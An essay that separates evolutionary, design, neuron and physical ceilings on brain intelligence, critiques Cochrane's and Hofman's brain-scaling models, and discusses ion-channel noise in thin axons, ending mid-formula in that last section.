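# Evolution's Best Brain Size and the Physical Limits of Intelligence

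## Two ceilings on brains: what pays in offspring and what physics allows

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, and some neuroscientists and engineers hold that it is near the limit of possible intelligence. That view often combines two claims. The first, from evolutionary biology, is that natural selection stopped enlarging the human brain at the size beyond which more brain tissue would have reduced the number of surviving children. The second, from physics, is that the laws of nature rule out a brain much more intelligent than ours. Either claim can be true while the other is false. Selection could have stopped because food was scarce, at a size where physics would have allowed a far more capable brain. A physical barrier could also lie just above us even if human brains were still growing. It therefore matters which claim an argument for a ceiling near the human level proves.

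Popular accounts tend to blur the two ceilings. According to the subtitle of *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American article by the journalist Douglas Fox, the laws of physics will probably keep human brains from becoming ever more powerful. But in the same article Simon Laughlin, a Cambridge neuroscientist whose calculations supply much of its physics, doubts that brains face a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns, with each further investment in brain less worthwhile than the last. In evolution, how worthwhile an investment is depends on how many offspring it adds.

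The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, a press release for an article on the evolution of thinking, also treats evolutionary trade-offs as a limit on intelligence. It opens by warning that there are limits on how smart humans can get, and supports this by pointing out that traits involve trade-offs. Being eight feet tall might be nice, for example, but most hearts could not pump blood that high. The article itself makes a much weaker claim, that selection produces the best outcome available under the constraints of body and environment. It explicitly says this does not mean that nobody can improve the human mind.

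### Brain vocabulary, costs and fitness

A *neuron* is a nerve cell that sends electrical pulses along a fibre called an *axon*. The tips of the axon's branches form synapses, or contact points, with other cells. Many axons have a fatty insulation called myelin, which speeds up the pulses. *White matter* consists mainly of long, insulated axons, while grey matter contains the cell bodies of the neurons. Roughly, grey matter does the computing and white matter provides the connections. Fox reports that the volume of white matter grows faster than that of grey matter from smaller-brained species to larger-brained ones, so wiring takes up a growing share of the brain.

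Wiring also involves what biologists call a *trade-off*, in which improving one feature worsens another. In a larger brain the neurons lie further apart, so pulses take longer to arrive. Thicker axons carry pulses faster, but they use more energy. According to Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist whom Fox interviewed, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises the speed of its pulses by only about 40 per cent. Thicker axons also take up more room, which pushes the neurons further apart again.

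The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but burns about 20 per cent of the calories that a resting body uses. In the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, communication accounts for 80 per cent of the energy. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023) adds that the body cannot reduce the brain's energy supply during starvation, and that an interruption generally does lasting harm to the brain's development and performance. It infers that an animal's brain size presumably depends on how much energy the animal can keep supplying. This limit is separate from any limit on what a brain could do if its energy came from elsewhere.

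Brain size also differs from intelligence. A cow's brain is well over 100 times larger than a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter; part of the extra tissue controls its bigger body. Because intelligence is hard to define and harder to calculate, models that compute a ceiling usually use *processing capacity* as a stand-in, such as the number of memory comparisons a brain could make per unit of time.

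Finally, *fitness* is the expected number of surviving offspring that a trait leads to in a given environment or, more strictly, the expected number of gene copies. Abrams (2009), a philosophical paper on the concept, traces the idea to definitions from the late 1970s that based fitness on the probabilities of reproductive outcomes. The word "expected" matters because lightning can kill a well-adapted animal before it breeds, which doesn't make its traits any worse. The environment matters even more here, because the same brain can raise fitness where food is plentiful and greatly lower it where food is scarce.

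### Four ceilings

It helps to separate four ceilings rather than two, because "what physics allows" can mean the limit on a bigger human brain, on nerve cells in general, or on any thinking machine.

The *fitness optimum* is the brain size at which the offspring gained from a slightly larger brain would equal the offspring lost. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, a study of small freshwater fish, describes the field's general framework as a balance between the fitness gains from better cognition and the extra energy a larger brain uses. It cites Darwin and several others for this idea, and acknowledges that more than a century of research has not settled how brain sizes came to differ. Another guppy study, *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*, proposes that brain size varies among vertebrates because their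 optima differ, probably as a result of differences in ecology.

If that proposal is right, intelligence in most animals stops far below the physical limits of nerve tissue. A mouse's brain is clearly not the limit of what neurons can do, since smarter animals' brains are also made of neurons. We know of no animal smarter than humans, which may be part of why our own stopping point looks like a physical barrier.

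I use *design limit* to mean the most capable brain reachable by enlarging or adjusting the existing primate brain plan, which is a narrower limit than the one physics sets. Jon Kaas, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, found with his colleagues that neurons in the primate cortex barely grow as the brain gets larger, whereas those of most other mammals do. Brain mass doubles from the marmoset to the owl monkey, and the number of neurons roughly doubles too. In rodents, the same doubling of mass adds only 60 per cent more neurons. Fox gives the human brain a round figure of 100 billion neurons, and a brain on the rodent plan would have to weigh 45 kilograms to hold that many. We therefore can't work out the largest sensible primate brain from the largest sensible rodent brain. The estimates by the neuroscientist Michel Hofman and the engineer Peter Cochrane of where a larger human brain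 would stop gaining are estimates of the design limit.

The *neuron limit* is the most capable brain that could be made of nerve cells in any arrangement. It is higher than the design limit if there is a better arrangement that our ancestors' brains could not have reached by small steps, and there is reason to think evolution misses such arrangements. Heinrich Reichert, a developmental neurobiologist at the University of Basel, points out in Fox's article that evolution cannot start from scratch and has to work with parts that are half a billion years old. But Gerhard Roth, of the University of Bremen, notes that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have brains that look very different but use the same basic circuits for vision, smell, navigation and the memory of events. Fox reads this as a hint that life may have arrived at the best neural blueprint. I find this hint weak,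 because selection favoured circuits that used little energy as well as circuits that worked well. The shared arrangement may therefore do the most for the energy it uses and still be much less capable than the best possible one.

Last, the *physical limit* is the most capable thinking system, of any material, that the laws of physics allow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a paper on how fast artificial intelligence might improve itself, compares neurons with physical limits. Neurons fire about 2 to 200 times a second, and their signals travel at 1 to 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each neural operation gives off about a million times the thermodynamic minimum heat, the least that physics permits for irreversibly processing one bit of information at a given temperature.

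The heat figure is based on rough inputs. Yudkowsky assumes some 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once a second, and says that his sources for the rate ranged from 0.003 to 10 times a second. Even at the top of that range, the brain's 20 watts could power about seven million minimum-energy operations per synaptic event. The gap is therefore wide on any of his inputs, but its meaning is less clear, because one synaptic event may do the work of many one-bit operations and faster signaling does not necessarily mean better thinking. The figures do show that a limit on nerve cells is not necessarily a limit on matter in general.

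The order of the four ceilings follows from their definitions. The brain at the fitness optimum has a primate plan, so its ability cannot exceed the design limit. Every adjusted primate brain consists of nerve cells, so the design limit cannot exceed the neuron limit. Every system of nerve cells is a physical system, so the neuron limit cannot exceed the physical limit. The definitions do not determine how large the gaps are, so all four ceilings might be close together just above human ability, or each might be far above the one before.

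A limit on one ceiling also applies to the ceilings below it, but not to those above it. If someone proved that no physical system could think much better than a human being, the same limit would apply to the three lower ceilings. Proof that a bigger primate brain would gain nothing would still leave open what nerve cells in another arrangement, or other materials, could do.

### Where selection stops

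To find a fitness optimum, biologists build an optimality model. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* describes how they decide which values the trait could take, then write down the function that gives fitness at each value. The model predicts the value with the highest fitness. *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, by McNamara, Houston and Collins, likewise calls a strategy optimal if it maximises fitness. A larger brain may improve hunting, but it also increases hunger, makes birth harder and lengthens childhood. To weigh these effects against each other, biologists measure each by its effect on the number of offspring.

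The *marginal benefit* of a small addition to the brain is the number of offspring it adds, and the *marginal cost* is the number it takes away. While the marginal benefit is larger, individuals with slightly bigger brains leave more descendants, and the average brain grows. When the marginal cost is larger, the average brain shrinks. Average brain size stops changing when the two are equal.

The same reasoning applies to the whole body. Yudkowsky argues that in a species near evolutionary equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should increase fitness by the same amount whether it goes to the immune system or the brain. If the immune system offered much more, selection would shift energy there until the returns were equal. He also gives an example of why brain size is a poor guide to ability, in which a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of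 20. If extra thinking adds little to fitness, the brain will shrink and its owner will think exactly as well as before. If extra thinking adds a lot, the brain may grow. The best brain size therefore depends on the brain's efficiency as well as the food supply.

The rule holds only under certain conditions. Orzack and Sober, in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, call optimality models "censored" because they leave out every evolutionary force except selection. In particular, the models assume that genetic drift, the random change in how common genes are, had little effect, and that mutation did not push the trait in a particular direction. A real species might be away from its optimum because either assumption fails, or because it has not had time to reach it, which is one of the shortfalls of evolution that Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) list in *The Wisdom of Nature*. For this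 argument I will assume the case most favorable to the rule, in which selection has worked perfectly and today's brain is exactly at the optimum.

### An invented example

Let v be brain size relative to today's human brain, so v = 2 is a brain twice as large. The brain's effects are measured in surviving offspring, added to a baseline that does not depend on the brain. All the numbers are made up.

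Suppose that a brain of size v brings a benefit of 5v − v² offspring and costs 3v. Today's brain then gains 4 and costs 3, which leaves a surplus of 1. A brain half as large again gains 5.25 and costs 4.5, and the surplus drops to 0.75. A brain of twice today's size gains 6 and costs 6, so nothing remains. In general the effect on fitness is

5v − v² − 3v = 2v − v²

and this peaks at v = 1. The marginal figures agree: the marginal benefit is 5 − 2v, the marginal cost is always 3, and they meet at v = 1. The benefit taken alone goes on rising until v = 2.5. In this imaginary species selection stops at 40 per cent of the size at which a brain would be most useful.

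If food becomes easier to find, so that feeding the brain subtracts only 2v from the benefit, fitness becomes 3v − v² and its peak moves to v = 1.5. The benefit still peaks at 2.5, because easier access to food doesn't change what a brain of a given size does for its owner.

The same optimum can come from curves with different shapes. If the benefit is 3v, each addition to the brain is as useful as the last, and if the cost is 1.5v², each addition raises the cost by more than the last. Fitness is then 3v − 1.5v², which still peaks at v = 1. This time the benefit itself has no peak. A brain ten times as large as the optimum would be ten times as useful, but its cost would exceed its benefit.

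A biologist who studied either species at its present brain size would find a marginal benefit of 3 and a marginal cost of 3. Observing them under better conditions might not distinguish them either. If the marginal cost fell by a third, both species would settle at a brain size of 1.5. Their brain sizes would differ only if the cost fell much further.

| Cost of a brain | Best size if benefit is 5v − v² and cost starts at 3v | Best size if benefit is 3v and cost starts at 1.5v² |
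|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 1 | 1 |
| One third lower | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Two thirds lower | 2 | 3 |
| Nothing | 2.5 | No upper limit |

The difficulty is general, because fitness is benefit minus cost, and adding the same amount to both leaves fitness unchanged at every size. For example, a benefit of 3v and a cost of v + v² give a fitness of 2v − v², the same curve as for the species whose benefit peaked at 2.5. So someone who knew the fitness of every possible brain size still could not tell whether the benefit has a peak.

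Measuring the cost separately helps, and the cost is easier to measure than the benefit. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), a model of brain growth in our lineage, takes the brain's metabolic costs from existing data. But knowing the cost and the size at which evolution stopped enlarging the brain gives only the slope of the benefit at today's size, not how the benefit changes at sizes no human brain has reached.

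### From offspring back to ability

In the example, benefit means offspring, whereas the view that human brains are near a ceiling is about intelligence. Yudkowsky separates benefit into two steps: how much cognition a larger brain gives, and how many offspring the extra cognition gives. He notes that John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived, had one child. A benefit curve can therefore flatten either because larger brains stop thinking better or because better thinking stops mattering for survival and reproduction. In the second case, even if someone could find the peak of the benefit curve, it would not be the peak of ability.

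As long as extra brain tissue has some drawback for reproduction, selection stops enlarging the brain while the benefit is still rising. In both invented species, the benefit in offspring was still rising at a rate of 3 when growth stopped at v = 1. If that benefit came from better thinking, then ability was still rising too, which seems to count against the ceiling view.

That inference depends on which effects count as benefits and which as costs. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a model in which brains grow because they store useful knowledge, measures both in fitness, much as the invented example does. Its costs include calories, harder births, slower development and "organizational challenges". The first three fall on the rest of the body or the mother, but the fourth could be a loss of thinking power that the model has counted as a cost. If slower signals make a larger brain think worse,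 and a model counts that damage as a cost, the benefits it measures can keep rising while actual ability falls.

The size at which evolution stopped enlarging brains is not enough to determine where ability peaks, or whether it peaks at all. That takes other evidence, and each of the following sections states which of the four ceilings its evidence bears on.

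## Scaling models that put a maximum on the size of a useful brain

Some researchers have tried to calculate the brain size at which ability would peak, leaving offspring aside. Their scaling models extend the pattern of how the parts of a brain change as brains get bigger to sizes no primate has reached. A model has a maximum if, beyond some size, extra tissue makes the brain work worse. The two models discussed most fully here are Peter Cochrane's and Michel Hofman's. Both men wrote that humans are near the limit, but the maximum each calculated is well above our brain size.

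### Heat and blood vessels

Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick began *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (1995) with heat. They assumed that the brain gives off 50 watts in a well-insulated cavity about 10 centimetres across. The usual estimate is about 20 watts, and Hofman gives only 15 in *Evolution of the human brain* (2014), so their figure, if anything, overstates the heat problem.

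Blood has to carry heat away from the brain, because a brain that relied on losing heat through the skull would overheat whenever the air was warmer than blood. A hotter brain needs cooler blood or more of it. Large mammals such as whales have hearts that pump far more blood than ours, so Cochrane and his co-workers did not think the heart limited brain size. They asked instead whether the blood vessels of a larger brain would need too much pressure or take up too much room.

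Arteries split into smaller and smaller branches, and veins collect the blood in the same pattern. Cochrane and colleagues modeled a doubling of brain volume by joining two brains of the original size and adding one artery and one vein that reach the join. The new vessels are wider than the old ones, so blood meets less drag in them. Pushing blood through each added level of branching takes about 0.63 times the pressure needed for the level below it, and the total stays under 7.2 kilopascals however many levels are added. A human heart supplies about 13 kilopascals, so blood pressure does not limit brain size.

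The space that blood vessels take up limits the size of a useful brain, but the limit is far above the present human size. In one scaling model, the share of the brain that vessels fill doubles each time the brain's diameter doubles. Vessels fill about a fourteenth of the human brain today, so after three doublings they would fill about four sevenths. The brain would then have 512 times its present volume, with more than 200 times the present volume left for thinking.

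Hofman relies on this result when he writes that heat and metabolism are unlikely to constrain the brain until it is ten times its present size. In the original, the factor of ten refers to diameter, which means a thousand times the volume.

### Thicker axons

Cochrane's group focused on a limit from signal processing, which depends on how they defined intelligence. They define an intelligent system as one that compares the current state of its surroundings with memories of past states, actions and situations. It is more intelligent if it reaches more memory per unit of time and takes in more bits per second from the senses. They acknowledge that this leaves out whether the system uses smart algorithms. They count each synapse as one memory element. An incoming signal must be able to reach any memory, so the relevant time is how long a pulse takes to cross the brain plus the delay at each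 synapse on the way.

Thicker axons shorten the crossing. A pulse moves along a fibre because the voltage at one point spreads ahead and triggers the next stretch, and the further the voltage spreads, the faster the pulse advances. The distance is roughly

λ = √(rₘ / rᵢ)

where rₘ is the electrical resistance of the fibre's membrane and rᵢ the resistance of the fluid inside. Doubling the fibre's radius halves rₘ and quarters rᵢ, so λ and the speed grow by a factor of √2, the gain of about 40 per cent already mentioned, while the fibre takes up four times the space. On this rule an axon needs 16 times the space to double its speed. Further on, however, Cochrane and colleagues use a cheaper rule, in which four times the space is enough. The first rule suits bare fibres. The second suits the insulated fibres of white matter, whose speed rises in step with their diameter according to de Lussanet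 (2015), in *How the flow and processing of information shapes the cerebrum*, a preprint on how mammal brains scale.

They use the rule that requires less extra volume to calculate what a larger brain would gain. Thickening every axon enough to double the speed of its pulses quadruples the brain's volume. The brain is then 1.59 times as wide, so a pulse crosses it in 79 per cent of the old time. That makes the brain about 26 per cent faster, and they conclude that quadrupling its size improves intelligence by "a mere 25%".

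They then subtract an allowance for blood vessels, which reduces the gain to 15 per cent. This subtraction is too large by their own rule, under which the share taken by vessels doubles when the diameter doubles and the volume is therefore eight times as large. At four times the volume, the share would rise from 7 to about 11 per cent, and the gain would still be about 20 per cent.

### Three brains with different wiring

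The other trade-off concerns the number of connections. If every synapse had a direct path to every other, a signal could reach any memory in one step, but the paths would fill an enormous space. With fewer links, a signal must pass through several synapses in turn. For M synapses with I links each, Cochrane and colleagues give the number of steps and the number of paths as

steps = log M / log I

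paths = I × M / 2

Axons take up more room than synapses, so the brain's volume grows in proportion to the number of paths, and its diameter in proportion to the cube root of that number. Each step takes 2 milliseconds, and pulses travel at 10 metres a second. This calculation uses 10¹⁵ for M, although the paper uses 10¹⁴ elsewhere.

They compare a normal brain, with 10,000 links per synapse, to a binary brain, with two links per synapse, and a fully interconnected brain, with a path from every synapse to every other. The diameters they state for the last two do not follow from their own rule. Going from 10,000 links to 2 cuts the number of paths by a factor of 5,000 and the diameter by a factor of 17, from 10 centimetres to about 0.6, but they give 1.25 centimetres. Full connection multiplies the paths by 10¹¹ and the diameter by about 4,600, which makes a brain about 460 metres across,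 but they give 100 metres.

The table below recalculates all three with their rule and adds a fourth brain that they did not list, with 1,000 links per synapse.

| Links per synapse | Steps | Time at synapses | Stated diameter | Diameter by the volume rule | Time to cross | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (binary) | 50 | 100 ms | 1.25 cm | 0.6 cm | 0.6 ms | about 100 ms |
| 1,000 (added) | 5 | 10 ms | none | 4.6 cm | 4.6 ms | 14.6 ms |
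| 10,000 (normal) | 3.75 | 7.5 ms | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 ms | 17.5 ms |
| 10¹⁵ (full) | 1 | 2 ms | 100 m | 460 m | 46 s | 46 s |

Despite the errors in the diameters, the normal brain is still far quicker than the two extremes in the original comparison. But a comparison with two absurd brains cannot show that the normal one is best. The brain with 1,000 links is quicker than the normal one and less than half as wide. Cochrane and colleagues missed this because they looked for the point where the time at the synapses equals the time to cross the brain, and they call the human figure of about 10,000 links "the ideal trade-off". The sum of the two times is smallest at a little under 1,000 links.

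The volume rule is also crude, and at best it gives proportions. Under this rule, separate paths connect the synapses to one another, even though each synapse is already a link between two neurons. The normal brain would contain 5 × 10¹⁸ of these paths, each taking up about a ten-thousandth of a cubic micrometre. A single fibre one micrometre thick and 10 centimetres long takes up nearly 80,000 cubic micrometres.

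The calculation that gave 25 per cent is based on a larger brain with thicker axons but the same number of synapses, and this assumption matters more than any of these slips. Intelligence, as they define it, rises with the amount of memory reached per unit of time. Suppose the brain instead grows to four times its volume by adding synapses, each with 10,000 links as before. It is then 15.9 centimetres across, and a signal needs about 24 milliseconds instead of 17.5. The brain reaches four times as much memory in 1.35 times the time, so by their definition it is almost three times as intelligent.

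Nothing in that sum levels off near the size of the human brain. If the number of synapses can grow and blood vessels take up space according to the earlier rule, the peak comes at more than nine times the brain's current diameter. This figure shows how much the position of the maximum depends on choosing to hold the number of synapses fixed, though it isn't a sensible forecast.

### How near is "near the limit"?

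For their final plot, Cochrane and colleagues varied the number of links from 2 to 100,000 and the axon speed from 1 to 400 metres a second. The plot has a broad plateau. The human brain lies 20 to 30 per cent below the best value, which belongs to a brain about twice the volume of ours.

In their closing section they give a different figure, putting us within 10 to 20 per cent of the "absolute maximum before we suffer anatomical and/or mental deficiencies". They do not derive one figure from the other. The second may allow for the drawbacks of a bigger head, but the only such drawback they stress is inertial shock, the damage a heavy brain suffers when the head speeds up or stops suddenly. They had earlier set shock aside as the least important factor on their list.

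The estimate of the best brain size also varies. It is about twice today's volume in the discussion of the plot, but the summary that follows gives a diameter of about 10 centimetres, which the paper treats as today's size. The list of results at the start gives a maximum effective diameter of 10 to 20 centimetres, an eightfold range in volume. The 10-centimetre figure is also too low for today's brain, since a sphere with the 1,400 cubic centimetre volume of a human brain is nearly 14 centimetres across.

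They defend the plot by pointing out that the plateau is flat, so large errors in the inputs barely change the conclusions. This is a fair defense of the plateau's height, but a small error in the inputs can move its highest point a long way. The claim that the best brain has about twice our volume is therefore much less secure than the claim that it would be only modestly better than ours.

The headline claim, that the human brain is at or near the capability limit of a neuron-based system, therefore holds only if "near" is read generously. Cochrane and colleagues argue in detail only against a tenfold improvement by genetic engineering. They consider this severely difficult because it would require faster transmission, faster synapses, shorter pulses and better cooling all at once. Their own plot shows a gain of a third, which would not need such drastic changes. They also repeat the myth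 that we use less than 10 per cent of our mental capacity, which, if true, would mean that today's brain was capable of much more.

The paper says humans may be near the pinnacle "using current cellular carbon technology". Our brains are in stasis, but it predicts that silicon systems will go on improving exponentially for a considerable time, and it even suggests that the next step in evolution might be to adopt silicon as the medium of intelligence. The paper therefore makes no claim about the physical limit. It claims a neuron limit, but it tests only two changes to a human-type brain, in connectivity and in axon speed, so its result is an estimate of the design limit.

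### White matter and the room it leaves

Hofman derives his maximum from the share of the brain that each kind of tissue takes up, without using speeds or delays. He had presented the idea earlier in a chapter of *Brain evolution in hominids* (Hofman, 2001). According to the chapter's summary, we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence.

Hofman's model rests on measurements from anthropoid primates, the group that includes monkeys, apes and humans. When one such brain is twice as large as another, its grey matter is 1.98 times as large and its white matter 2.36 times as large. White matter grows faster because it holds the fibres that connect modules of cortex, and the number of possible connections rises faster than the number of modules. If each of 10 modules had its own fibre to every other, there would be 90 fibres, and 100 modules would need 9,900. Brains avoid most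 of this wiring by connecting each module to only a small part of the rest. Hofman estimates that a human module has links to about a thousand others, so a signal between any two modules passes through about two synapses.

White matter's share of the brain rises from 9 per cent in the pygmy marmoset to about 35 per cent in humans. If the trend held, it would make up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement*, a study of anthropoid primates, cites earlier findings that the cortex grows out of proportion to the rest of the brain because of its white matter, while grey matter keeps pace.

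Subtracting the grey and white matter that the trends predict for the cortex from a brain's total volume leaves the space for everything else, such as the brain stem and the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the head that helps to coordinate movement. This space grows with the brain until it peaks at 366 cubic centimetres, when the whole brain measures about 3,500 (3,575 on the plotted curve), and then it shrinks. It reaches zero at about 8,750 cubic centimetres, where the brain would be all cortex. Hofman calls this volume an absolute upper limit for a primate brain, one that no brain would approach without a radical change in its organisation.

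Hofman's first figure, 3,500 cubic centimetres, is his limit on processing capacity. It is two to three times the human brain volume, and he expects larger brains to become less efficient. But his curve shows the volume of tissue outside the cortex, not how much information the brain processes, and the number of cortical neurons keeps rising past the curve's peak. Hofman reasons that a very large brain may integrate its signals worse when the parts outside the cortex shrink, which could be true. But the model doesn't calculate integration, so the link between the volume of the brain stem and cerebellum and processing capacity is an assumption.

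Hofman writes that modern humans are at about two-thirds of "that maximum", just after mentioning a limit on processing power. The two-thirds appears to be a share of the maximum volume of brain tissue outside the cortex, which is 366 cubic centimetres on his curve, compared with about 240 in humans. It is not a share of attainable intelligence or of total brain size, since human brain volume is about 40 per cent of the volume at the peak.

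### How firm is 3,500?

The remainder is the small number left after subtracting two large numbers from a third. At the peak, cortex makes up about 90 per cent of the brain, so a modest error in either trend greatly changes the remaining 10 per cent.

Hofman estimates that white matter grows as brain volume to the power 1.241 ± 0.020. A curve rebuilt from his published exponents, percentages and end point peaks at about 3,600 cubic centimetres, as expected. Keeping his value of 22 per cent white matter for a monkey brain of 100 cubic centimetres but raising the exponent to 1.261 lowers the peak to about 2,500 cubic centimetres. Lowering the exponent to 1.221 raises the peak to about 5,400. The uncertainty in this one exponent therefore puts the best brain size anywhere from less than twice to almost four times our own.

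Two of his other figures fit the extrapolation badly. The trend implies that a brain of human size is about 41 per cent white matter, but he gives about 35 per cent for humans. He also reports that the cerebellum keeps a constant share of 10 to 15 per cent of the brain across groups of mammals. At the supposed peak, the model leaves only 10 per cent for the cerebellum, the brain stem and all the other parts together. Either the cerebellum's share would fall below that range in large primate brains, or the trends for the cortex would change before brains reached the peak.

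*Folding of the cerebral cortex in mammals* (Prothero and Sundsten, 1984) models how the cortex folds. Nerve fibres enter and leave each fold through its neck, where it joins the white matter below. Prothero and Sundsten called this opening the gyral window, after the gyri, the ridges of the folded surface. According to Hofman's summary of the model, the total area of these windows increases with brain size up to 2,800 cubic centimetres. In a larger brain, the cortical surface would keep expanding while the windows shrank, so distant regions would communicate less well and responses would slow down.

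de Lussanet thinks the maximum is a product of the model's simplified shape. Prothero and Sundsten treated the white matter as a cube whose surface carries identical ridges, with grooves of equal depth between them. In a large brain of that shape the ridges would have no room for white matter. Real grooves vary a lot in depth, even next to each other, so he doubts that an actual brain would run into the problem. The sperm whale also counts against a strict reading. By his figures an elephant's cerebrum measures about 2.5 litres and the sperm whale's brain is 60 per cent larger, so it comes to about 4 litres. A working mammal brain has therefore passed the size where the windows should start to close, though its existence does not tell us how well it thinks for its size.

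### Later measurements and a rival law

Newer data support the pattern behind these models more than the maximum itself. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* combined brain scans from 14 primate species spanning a 350-fold range in brain size. White matter grew more slowly than the surface of the cortex. Larger brains had fewer long-range connections, longer paths between regions and more tightly knit local networks, and their left and right halves were wired less alike. This fits Hofman's view that the wiring of big brains falls short of what full connection would require, even though it takes up more of the space. Longer paths may slow a brain down, but they may also go along with specialised regions that each do more by themselves. Scans of the wiring cannot show which effect is larger.

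The trend also differs between rodents and primates. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013) found in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* that primates have less white matter than rodents with a similar number of cortical neurons, and that a smaller fraction of those neurons send fibres through it. White matter also grows much faster in rodents as the cortex gains neurons. Hofman's limit of 3,500 cubic centimetres is for primates, and a similar calculation would presumably give rodents a lower one.

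de Lussanet offers a different formula altogether. Where Hofman's exponent makes the share of white matter rise without end, de Lussanet's makes it level off, at half the volume of the cerebrum in very large brains. He reports that it fits the measurements of mammal brains about as well as an exponent does. On his curve, cortex and wiring would never crowd out the rest of the brain, so there would be no peak of the kind that Hofman found. The difference lies entirely in the sizes for which there are few or no brains to measure, which is the range that a ceiling estimate needs.

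His own law assumes that every square millimetre of cortex holds the same number of neurons, but Hofman cites newer primate counts that contradict this. The human data also depart systematically from the law. Still, it leads him to see large brains as working more like a cluster of connected local centres than like one central processor, which is a less gloomy view than Hofman's.

De Lussanet also suggests that the folded cortex is a local optimum, a design that small changes cannot improve even though a very different one might be better. Folding makes many distances unnecessarily long, such as those between the two sides of a groove. He thinks bird brains, which are built as clusters of cells instead of a folded sheet, probably don't have this problem. If he is right, the neuron limit is higher than the design limit. The models in this section can't be used to estimate the difference, because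 they all assume a folded mammalian cortex.

Hofman does not rule out that new structures might evolve or that existing ones might specialise further. But he sees no way for the brain to improve step by step within the existing "Bauplan", the German word for a body's building plan. Even this claim is stronger than his own result supports, because in his model processing capacity keeps rising until the brain is two to three times as large as ours.

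### Counting comparisons

Both lines of work use processing capacity as a proxy for intelligence, but the same amount of processing can achieve very different things. Finding a word among 100,000 unsorted entries may take 100,000 comparisons. If the entries are in alphabetical order, 17 are enough, since each comparison halves what is left. Cochrane and colleagues would score the two searches by the number of comparisons per second and ignore the sorting. They treat anything short of comparing a signal with all related memories as partial processing, which puts the more intelligent method at a disadvantage. A brain with better methods but no extra tissue would not count as more intelligent.

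They leave the other half of their definition, the number of bits coming in from the senses, out of the calculation because they do not compare different systems. They estimate that the eyes supply about 100 million bits per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), a review of measurements spanning most of a century, puts the throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, with examples from perception, action and imagination. If people receive ten million times more information than they act on, more input is unlikely to make anybody much more intelligent. How the brain selects from that input probably matters more, and the definition excludes it.

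Hofman uses the complexity of the circuits in the cortex as a stand-in for intelligence, which allows for differences in organisation. But his maximum depends only on volumes, and the same volume of cortex can hold better or worse circuits.

### More processing as better survival

Both papers link processing capacity to evolution through the same premise. Cochrane and colleagues write that organisms that extract information from the environment more efficiently are better at sustaining themselves and their offspring. Hofman says that the more information a brain receives and the faster it processes that information, the better the organism's chances of survival. He makes this claim conditional on processing ability driving evolution, but he never returns to the condition.

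Taken literally, the premise ignores the burden of supporting a brain. It implies that the animals whose brains process the most information leave the most offspring, so it treats the fitness optimum and the design limit as the same. In the previous section's invented example, selection stopped favoring larger brains while the benefit of size was still rising. Cochrane and colleagues list metabolic limits among their constraints, since the rest of the body has to support the brain, but they never quantify the burden of feeding a larger brain.

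Hofman notes that selection for larger brains in primates slows growth and reproduction, leading to single births, a longer childhood and later maturity. He concludes that this is unlikely to limit further growth of the human brain, since our ancestors' lifespan presumably doubled while their brains more than tripled in size. That may show that the body can accommodate a bigger brain, but not that people with bigger brains would raise more children.

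Cochrane and colleagues' own results make it hard to maintain that more processing always means better survival and that nothing else counts. If that were true, selection should still be enlarging the human brain towards the processing maximum, which is at twice our brain's volume in one model and two to three times in the other. But they say our brains have been in stasis for many thousands of years. Stasis well below the maximum is what we would expect if selection had stopped enlarging the brain at a fitness optimum. Stasis has other possible causes, such as a lack of suitable mutations, but the processing maximum isn't one of them, because the human brain hasn't reached it in either model.

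## Calculations on single nerve fibres: noise, speed and energy

In Hofman's and Cochrane's models, wiring crowds a large brain. Thinner axons would leave more room for cells and bring them closer together. Biophysicists have calculated how thin an axon can get before it stops carrying usable signals, and the limit depends on the proteins that produce the brain's electrical pulses.

### Why a thin axon fires by accident

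An *ion channel* is a protein in a cell's membrane that changes shape to open, letting charged atoms such as sodium or potassium flow through. The inside of a resting axon is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. A rise of roughly 15 millivolts makes sodium channels likely to open. Sodium then flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels a little way along the axon, so the pulse travels. Potassium channels open slightly later and bring the voltage back down.

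The voltage changes only the odds that a channel opens. Channels are so small that heat, the constant jostling of molecules, can flip them open or shut at any time. According to Fox's 2011 Scientific American article, a single channel isolated under a fine glass tube flutters on and off at random when researchers change the voltage. Laughlin describes this in the article as a compromise, because a channel with a stiffer "spring" would flip by accident less often, but the neuron would need more energy to switch it.

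A better protein might not help much either. A channel senses the voltage that nearby ions create, and those ions move at random. Betancourt and Machta (2026) calculate in *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function* that this randomness limits a single channel to an accuracy of about 10 millivolts over the time scale on which it opens, about 10 microseconds. Measured channels come close to this limit, which is not far below the 15 millivolts between rest and firing.

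Axons work reliably because they contain many channels. For N channels that are each open with probability p, White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the size of the random variation relative to the average current as

√((1 − p) / (N × p))

If each channel is open a tenth of the time, the current through 100 channels typically varies by 30 per cent and the current through 10,000 channels by 3 per cent. A thin axon has less membrane and so fewer channels.

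Each channel also matters more in a thin axon. In an axon of ordinary width, as Castelvecchi, in *Faster, Smaller, Better*, explains, a channel that opens by accident closes again before it has let in enough ions to matter. In a much thinner one, the same opening can set off a false pulse. Treating the axon as a long electrical cable shows why. If one sodium channel opens and stays open, the voltage next to it rises by about

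120 mV × A / (A + C)

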